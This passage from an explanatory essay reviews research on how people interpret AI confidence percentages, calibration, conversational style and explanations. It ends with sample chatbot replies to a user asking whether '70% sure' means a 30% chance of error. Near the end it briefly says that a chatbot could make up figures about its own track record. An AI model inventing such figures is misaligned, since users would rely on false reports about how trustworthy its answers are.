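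This is good evidence that people see more confidence in a system they believe is accurate, but the effect was small. A 25-point difference in past accuracy changed the ratings by less than 4 points. At that rate, the 8.5-point gap in the first experiment would require participants to believe that robots were over 50 points more accurate than people. The comparison is rough, since 44 choices may affect people less than the ideas about machines they have formed over a lifetime. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that people also have a general tendency to see machines as confident, which adds to the effect of beliefs about accuracy.

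They also suggest that perceived confidence may then strengthen the belief that the answers are accurate. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right about history 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Because of that belief, its answer also seems confident. If the user treats that confidence as further evidence and doubles the odds, they become 8 to 1, or about 89%. The user has then counted the same belief twice, since the answer provided no new evidence.

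In the experiment on advice, 52 people made their own choice about the images and then saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen. When the advice differed from their choice, they switched in about 30% of cases, and they switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm. This may have been because they thought the algorithm was better at the task, not because it seemed more confident.

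Participants saw only an agent's choice and how long the agent took to make it. They estimated the agent's confidence, not the chance that it was right. None of the agents was a chatbot or wrote sentences. The experiments therefore help explain why a plain answer can seem confident, but they don't show how people interpret a stated percentage.

### A conversational style

The way a chatbot talks can also make false answers more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants then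 rated the chatbot's credibility.

Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes two versions of a chatbot. Some people used a highly conversational version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while others used a less conversational one that gave instant, impersonal replies. People who used the highly conversational version found its false information more credible.

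Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style weakens people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Colombatto and Fleming, however, found that people see more confidence in machines than in humans. Both could be true if people think machines are good at spotting patterns but poor at giving personal advice, since a human manner would then help only with the advice. Colombatto and Fleming's results for emotions fit this idea, but neither study tested it. Liao and Sundar's conversational version was also slower than the other version. Quick choices looked more confident in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, so if speed had the same effect in Liao and Sundar's study, the friendly style outweighed it.

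The experiment measured credibility rather than perceived confidence. Participants may have believed the friendly chatbot because they liked it or because its reply seemed tailored to them. The two versions differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature mattered most. All the information was false, so the experiment also can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more willing to believe everything.

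Some versions of the chatbot warned people that its information might be wrong or let them check it. A small warning icon did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information. Nearly half of people checked when it was optional.

### A percentage of what?

"I'm 85% sure" sounds more exact than a friendly tone or a quick reply, but a probability of being right refers to a group of answers, and the sentence leaves out which group. The reader has to supply it, and may instead take the number to be a percentage of something else.

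Weather forecasts cause the same confusion. In a 2005 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three out of ten cases. New York was the only city where a majority gave this interpretation. In the European cities, the most popular interpretation was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most popular was that it would rain in 30% of the area.

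Similarly, some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took "85% confident" to mean that 85% of a response was accurate. In both cases, people read the chance of an event as a share of something they could picture. New Yorkers had long seen forecasts in this form, which may have taught them the intended meaning, though the cities differed in many other ways. Chatbot users have had much less time to learn what a confidence percentage means, and different products may calculate it differently.

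Technical papers can add to the confusion. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, write that a confidence score "indicates the chances that the ML model's prediction is correct". But the score they use in their experiments is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely predictions. With only two possible predictions, if the model gives one of them a probability *P*, then

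confidence score = |P − (1 − P)| = |2P − 1|

A prediction with a probability of 70% therefore gets a score of 40%, and a toss-up gets 0%. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a divorced or widowed person earns less than $50,000, with a score of 91.5%. If the person were married and everything else stayed the same, the score would be 43.6%. By the formula, that score means the model gave its prediction a probability of 71.8%, but a reader who took the score as the chance of being right would conclude that the prediction was probably wrong. Even the 71.8% is a chance of being right only if the model is calibrated.

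The score works well for ranking predictions from least to most certain, which is enough for some uses. But when researchers define a score as the chance of being correct and then calculate something else, users can understandably take the definition at face value.

### Why experience corrects the reading slowly

A user could discover that a model's percentages are too high by checking its answers, but this takes more checking than one might expect. Suppose a chatbot marks its answers "90%" and is right 75% of the time. A user checks 20 of them and decides to stop trusting the mark if five or more are wrong, which is the same as 15 or fewer being right. If each answer has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, then

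chance of an alarm = Σ C(20, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for every *k* from 5 to 20

Here *k* is the number of wrong answers, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 are wrong. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, *e* would be 0.10 and the chance of a false alarm would be 4.3%. With the actual error rate of 0.25, the chance of an alarm is 58.5%, so a user who checks 20 answers will miss the problem about two times in five.

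The user could instead reject the chatbot if it makes four or more errors. That would catch the problem 77% of the time, but it would also carry a 13% chance of a false alarm, which means rejecting a chatbot that really was right 90% of the time. The table shows the results for other numbers of checks if the user keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

| Answers checked | Errors needed for an alarm | Alarm if 90% are right | Alarm if 75% are right |
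|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 59% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 84% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 99% |

Most users probably check far fewer than 20 answers with the same mark, and few keep count. They may also check recipes and film dates and then rely on the chatbot for medical questions, where its error rate could differ. By the time they have checked enough answers, the company may have replaced the model.

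The calculation also assumes that the user recognizes every error. If the user notices only 40% of the errors, a chatbot that is wrong 25% of the time appears to be wrong 10% of the time, which is the error rate implied by "90%" confidence. The chatbot would then seem perfectly calibrated, and further checks of the same quality would make the user more certain that it is. This could easily happen, since people in Warren and colleagues' experiment had trouble spotting errors.

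Participants in MacCoun and colleagues' research could judge the witnesses' calibration because they had evidence of when each witness was right and wrong. Chatbot users rarely get such clear evidence, so they have less opportunity to correct misplaced trust in a chatbot's confidence.

### Is it a reasonable default?

When someone says "I'm 90% sure", people naturally take it to mean that the speaker has about a 90% chance of being right. For a listener who knows nothing about the speaker or the subject, the stated number is a better starting estimate than a random one. On this view, it is reasonable for people to take a chatbot's percentage at face value until they have better information.

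ConfidenceBench, the test of 15 models on private questions, gives this argument some support. A reader who had no idea whether an answer was right might give every answer a 50% chance, which always produces a Brier score of 0.25. Taking the stated percentages at face value would have given a better score than that for 13 of the 15 models. But for the research conjectures, a reader would have done better to give every problem a 50% chance than to use the model's forecasts.

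Readers usually also have some idea of how hard a question is. Someone who asks about an unsolved problem in mathematics knows that experts have failed to solve it, and so has reason to expect the model to fail whatever percentage it states. If the question is what the capital of France is, the reader has good reason to expect a correct answer even without a percentage. The default of reading confidence as the chance of being right works worst on difficult questions, where models tend to be most overconfident and readers are least able to notice.

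The argument also applies only when a model's answer includes a percentage for how likely it is to be right. An unhedged answer includes no such estimate, so a reader who finds it confident has assumed that confidence.

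## Which explanations correct the misreading?

Researchers have tried explaining what a confidence number means, whether to trust it and what it is based on. They want people to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance. None of these explanations achieves this reliably. Giving people something specific to check has produced better results.

Making people trust a model less is not enough. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of both, which is 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. After a general warning that the chatbot is overconfident, the user accepts only 60% of both, or 48 right and 12 wrong. The user has avoided six errors by giving up 24 good answers. A better explanation might lead the user to accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 68 right and 8 wrong. A simple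 measure distinguishes the two outcomes:

acceptance gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The gap is zero both before and after the warning, but 45 points after the better explanation.

Developers can also change how a model expresses uncertainty by recalibrating it, using first-person hedges, or matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. Users can still misunderstand these improved expressions, so explanations need to be tested separately.

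### A confidence score beside the prediction

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census sample earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw 40 profiles listing details such as age, occupation and marital status. They made their own prediction for each profile, then decided whether to use a model's prediction instead. Half the participants also saw a message saying how many times out of 10 the model was correct "on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures matched how often the model was right.

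Without the message, participants used the model's predictions about equally often whatever its confidence. With the message, they used them much more often when its confidence was above 80%. So did participants who had to decide whether to use a prediction without seeing it. The message therefore improved trust calibration, the match between how much people trust a prediction and how reliable it is, but it did not make participants' final predictions more accurate.

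Participants had nothing better to use when the model was unsure. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did worse than the model even on the profiles where its confidence was low. For any group of profiles,

gain from rejecting the model = own accuracy − model's accuracy

Suppose the model is right on 55% of a group of profiles and a person is right on 52%. A message that the model has a 45% chance of being wrong is true, but a person who responds by ignoring the model will be 3 percentage points less accurate than if they had followed it. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so the message changed few decisions.

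Zhang and colleagues' participants couldn't look up a stranger's income, so if they rejected the model's answer, they had to guess. Chatbot users can often check an answer they doubt, for example by looking up a claim about vitamins in an encyclopedia. A confidence score may be more useful to people who can check the answer.

### What the number means

That experiment showed scores only as frequencies, so we can't tell from it whether percentages would have worked as well. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared the two formats. Fifty people judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer or something benign, then saw a model's suggestion and could change their answer. The model was right on 12 of the 15 images.

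One group saw no confidence information. Another saw the model's original percentage, such as "AI Confidence: 82", and a third saw a recalibrated percentage, such as 72. The last group saw the recalibrated figure as a frequency. They were told that "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign" and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

The model contradicted a participant's first judgement 375 times. Only people in the frequency group switched to the model's suggestion more often when its confidence was higher. The two percentage groups showed no sign of such a link.

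Frequencies also affected how sure people were of their own answers, which they rated from 0 to 100. When a participant and the model agreed on a wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by an average of 13 points with no confidence information and 10 points with the original percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the frequency. When people first disagreed with the model but ended up with the right answer, their confidence rose by about one point with either the frequency or no confidence information, but fell by 13 points with the recalibrated percentage.

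None of the formats reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. When a wrong suggestion contradicted their first judgement, people adopted it 57% of the time in the frequency group and 44% in the group given no confidence information, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all four groups, the published counts imply that people adopted 53% of the suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether those suggestions were right or wrong.

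People in the frequency group could follow the model's confidence and still adopt its errors, because that confidence was a poor guide to when the model was wrong. Its average original confidence was 88%, and on the three images it got wrong it was 94%, 82% and 64%. The error at 94% was a melanoma that the model called benign, and 86% of participants had judged it correctly at first. Even someone who understood the frequency perfectly would have had a good reason to switch to the wrong answer.

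With three errors and about a dozen people in each group, the study is too small to show whether frequencies would help with a more informative signal. The wording may also have been harder than necessary. In the example, the model's chance of being right is 51 out of 72, or 71%, but a reader could easily mistake it for 51% or 72%. Participants did not report understanding the frequency better than the percentages. A simpler sentence, such as "Of 100 answers like this, 72 are right", would be closer to Zhang and colleagues' message, but neither study compared such a sentence with a percentage.

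### Whether to trust the number

A clearly worded frequency still misleads if it is wrong, and people seldom notice on their own. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time. The AI advising them was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

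After ten practice photos with no feedback, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI chose correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people assumed the AI was well calibrated. They had little chance of learning otherwise, because even with feedback, ten photos would have been too few to reliably reveal a 10-point gap.

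Participants then judged 30 more photos. The misuse rate, which measures how much people follow wrong advice, was 28% with the calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. The disuse rate, which measures how much they reject right advice, was 73% with the calibrated AI and 83% with the underconfident one. These rates are useful for comparing the groups, but they are not the shares of all wrong advice followed and all right advice rejected. If they were, the calibrated AI's group would have followed 28% of wrong advice and 27% of right advice, but it adopted 57% of the advice overall.

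The advice was equally accurate in every group, so this is good evidence that people act on stated percentages in this kind of task. The percentages influenced people much more than the confidence indicators that barely changed ratings of a chatbot screenshot, perhaps because participants in this task had to make decisions and saw many different percentages.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 other people about the AI's calibration before the practice photos. People with the overconfident AI read that such an AI might claim 90% confidence but be correct "merely 70% of the time". After each practice photo, they also learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the practice they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. The table compares the two experiments.

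| AI's average confidence | Explanation and feedback | Judged its calibration correctly | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gained with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

After the explanation, most people knew that the overconfident AI was overconfident, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. Their average trust rating for its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as good as before. With the underconfident AI, the explanation did not significantly change what people did. In both experiments, people gained about 12 points of accuracy when the AI was calibrated, more than they gained from any explanation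 of bad calibration.

Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident computer much as they would judge an arrogant colleague. The example in the statement may also have contributed, because it described a gap of 20 points between confidence and accuracy, while the AI's real gap was 10. Someone who applied the example to an answer marked "80%" would have given it a 60% chance of being right. That is below the 65% people could expect from their own judgement, so rejecting the answer would have seemed sensible. The correct estimate was about 70%, so the AI was slightly more likely to be right than the person.

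A statement of the AI's actual accuracy, such as "When this AI says 80%, it is right 70% of the time", might reduce misuse without increasing disuse, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They also gave people the statement and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one changed people's behaviour. They did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, which makes the comparison weaker than it would be within a single experiment.

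### What the uncertainty rests on

A different approach is to explain why the model is confident or unsure. Le and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have raised or lowered the model's confidence without changing its prediction. For example, when a model is 70% confident that an employee will resign, the explanation might be that it would have been 40% confident if the employee's daily pay had been higher.

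One study had 180 participants, half doing a task about income and half doing one about employees leaving a company. In each task, 30 participants saw no explanations, 30 saw them in a table and 30 in a graph. Participants were shown three people at a time and picked the one for whom the model would be most confident. They gained a point for a correct choice and lost two for a wrong one. Both formats improved scores in both tasks, and participants who saw the explanations also trusted the model more.

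Neither result shows that participants relied on the model more appropriately. They predicted how confident the model would be, not whether it would be right, and they made no decisions with its help. Le and colleagues leave the effect on decisions to future work. Greater trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. The explanations may also have revealed some of the answers. In the paper's examples, one table shows how the model's confidence changes with marital status, and one question is about three people who differ only in marital status.

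*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people chose to use an AI's verdict or do more research. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The 208 participants assessed the AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened to reveal evidence. One group also read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another read an explanation of its verdict, and a third read a sentence that just repeated the verdict and percentage.

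| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, how confident they were in their own decisions, or how much they trusted the AI. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the repeated verdict, so their ratings were a misleading guide to what changed their decisions.

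One participant who read uncertainty explanations found some of them "very contradictory and confused". The published example lists passages of evidence that raised or lowered the AI's certainty but doesn't explain what the certainty percentage means. The researchers calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread over the two verdicts. Readers could easily have taken it for the chance that the verdict is right, which it can't be. In the windmill example, the AI judged the claim false with 31% certainty. If "false" had a 31% chance of being right, "true" would have a 69% chance, and the AI should have chosen "true".

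The explanations may also have had little to add because everyone could read the evidence. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas in an earlier study that Warren, Sun and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence next to the answer probably encouraged people to read it, but every group had evidence, so the study can't show how much it improved decisions. The results do suggest that explanations can replace checking, since 83% of people who saw no explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups who saw one.

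### Something to check

Explanations of an answer can help people find errors, depending on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from a law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. The table shows how often people in each of four groups of 20 agreed with a right answer and corrected a wrong one.

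| What people saw with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanations made better use of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which got 60% of the questions right. Showing people the model's probabilities had no clear benefit. But the selection of questions probably made those probabilities too high, because a strong model would normally get fewer than four in ten questions like these wrong. Calibrated probabilities might have helped more.

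Cohen and colleagues got different results with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing part of a pattern. Another 80 people saw an AI's answer either alone or with one of three additions: probabilities, a written explanation, or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. None of the additions significantly improved accuracy. People corrected 37.5% of wrong answers when they saw probabilities and 16.2% when they read a written explanation, but with groups of 20 even this difference could be due to chance. In a separate study of the same kind of puzzle, 27 people became more confident but not more accurate after reading or seeing an explanation.

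Participants did not fully use the information in the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the visual puzzles that accepted the AI's answer when its probability was far enough above that of the next option, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants. The 69.5% figure may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers worked out the rule after the experiment.

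Perhaps explanations helped with the logic questions because each question contains all the facts needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of an explanation against those facts and notice one that doesn't follow. A description of a visual pattern may be harder to check against the pattern, and when the question is about an obscure historical fact, the reader may have nothing to check the explanation against. This would also fit the earlier finding that longer explanations of exam answers made people more confident without helping them find errors.

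*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its puzzle game, a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person normally can't see which piece the AI picked. The researchers showed recordings of the game to 210 people in five groups. After each of the AI's moves, they asked participants whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. All the groups saw the same moves, but each was given different information.

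| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| Message and description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| The same, with hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Original message and the puzzle board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

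Giving people a precise description of the chosen piece reduced their acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely changed their acceptance of right ones. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at about 86 out of 100 with or without the description, but with it they found errors by comparing the description with the piece they had asked for.

Hedges improved the result further when the researchers put them only on moves they knew to be wrong, but no real system could do this because it would have to know which moves were wrong. When the researchers placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, people accepted 19 points fewer right moves than with the description alone and only 7 points fewer wrong ones. The AI sounded about equally unsure in both cases, but the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.50 on these moves, so the hedges based on it fell on right and wrong moves more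 or less at random.

The study measured people's intentions, not their actions in a live game, and some of the alternatives to accepting a move had little downside. Asking the AI to explain a correct move, for example, wastes only a few seconds. The AI was also right only about 36% of the time on the moves in the study, so people had more to gain from doubting it than they would with a more accurate system.

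### What people see for themselves

People can also learn about a model by watching how often it is right. Poelitz and colleagues summarize an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, in which a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct. The accuracy people observed more strongly affected whether they accepted the answers. Feedback may therefore have contributed much of the change in Li and colleagues' second experiment.

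People learn from experience how often a model is right overall more easily than they learn which of its answers to doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants found out whether the model had been right after each of 20 practice profiles and 40 real ones. Those who saw no confidence score used the model's predictions about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. They needed the score to tell which predictions were more likely to be right.

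A developer could give users a model's track record, so that they don't have to check dozens of answers to collect their own. People may give a printed record less weight than their own experience, and they may also misread it. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on a model more when told how accurate it was, even if the figure was 50% on a task with two options, which is no better than guessing. Since any number seems able to make a system look more dependable, a record should include the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

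### "So there is a 30% chance you are wrong?"

Suppose a chatbot says that a lack of thiamine causes beriberi and that it is 70% sure. The user asks, "You are 70% sure, so there is a 30% chance you are wrong?" The right reply depends on whether anyone has graded the chatbot's answers to similar questions.

Suppose experts have graded 200 of its medical answers marked "70%" and found 90 of them wrong. This is the same error rate as in the imaginary company's log, where 9 of 20 such answers were wrong. The chatbot could reply:

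> No, the chance that this answer is wrong is higher than that, about 45%. Experts checked 200 medical answers that I had marked "70%", and 90 were wrong. Before you rely on this one, you could check in a medical encyclopedia that beriberi is caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1).

"No, the chance is higher than that" corrects the user's estimate directly. The reply also gives the size of the error because Li and colleagues' participants overcorrected once they knew the AI was overconfident. If the experts had found 60 wrong answers, the reply should begin, "Yes, about 30%."

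The sentence with the counts uses a frequency because people in Cao and colleagues' study adjusted their reliance to the model's confidence only when they saw frequencies. It also names the group of answers, as Zhang and colleagues' message did, so that nobody takes "70%" to mean that 70% of this answer is right. Both studies used models that sort cases into two categories, not chatbots. Grading more answers gives a more precise error rate. With 9 wrong answers out of 20, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 26% to 66%, which includes the user's 30%. With 90 wrong out of 200, it runs from about 38% to 52%.

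The developer would have to supply these counts from tests of the same model, because a chatbot could make up figures about its own record.

"About 45%" repeats the information in the counts, but it saves the user a calculation and answers the question in the form they asked it. It might also prevent overcorrection, since a user who knows the right figure doesn't have to guess how much to subtract, though nobody has tested this. A 45% chance of error might alarm some users into ignoring an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

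The advice to look up beriberi gives the user a better option than guessing, an option Zhang and colleagues' participants lacked. It names the exact claim to check because people in Poelitz and colleagues' study found more errors when they had a precise description to compare with what they knew. Showing the encyclopedia entry beside the answer would probably work even better, judging by how many of Warren, Sun and colleagues' participants read evidence that was one click away.

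If nobody has graded the chatbot's answers to such questions, it could reply:

> I don't know. Nobody has checked how often my answers to questions like this are right when I write 70%, so the chance that this answer is wrong could be lower or higher than 30%. You can check this answer by looking up beriberi in a medical encyclopedia and seeing whether the cause it gives is a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1).

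"I don't know" is the honest answer, because no count supports the 30% or any other figure. The next sentence is included because most of Li and colleagues' participants assumed that the AI was well calibrated when nobody told them otherwise, and because one chatbot user in an earlier interview took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. That sentence is the least tested part of either reply, since Li and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, but never that its calibration was unknown. Users might ignore the answer, or they might keep the 30% because it is the only number they have.

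The reply uses "lower or higher" because stated percentages tend to be too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, and without a record it may be unclear which kind this is. Adding "and I'm probably wrong" just to be cautious would be a mistake, because in Poelitz and colleagues' study, hedges unrelated to the errors mainly led people to reject correct moves. The reply also doesn't suggest that an answer marked "95%" would be safer than this one. That may well be true, but showing it also requires graded answers.

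Researchers could test the two replies directly and fairly easily. They could give people a mixture of right and wrong answers marked "70%", show some people only the percentage and others one of the replies, and compare the acceptance gaps. They would need to let people look things up, since both replies depend on it.
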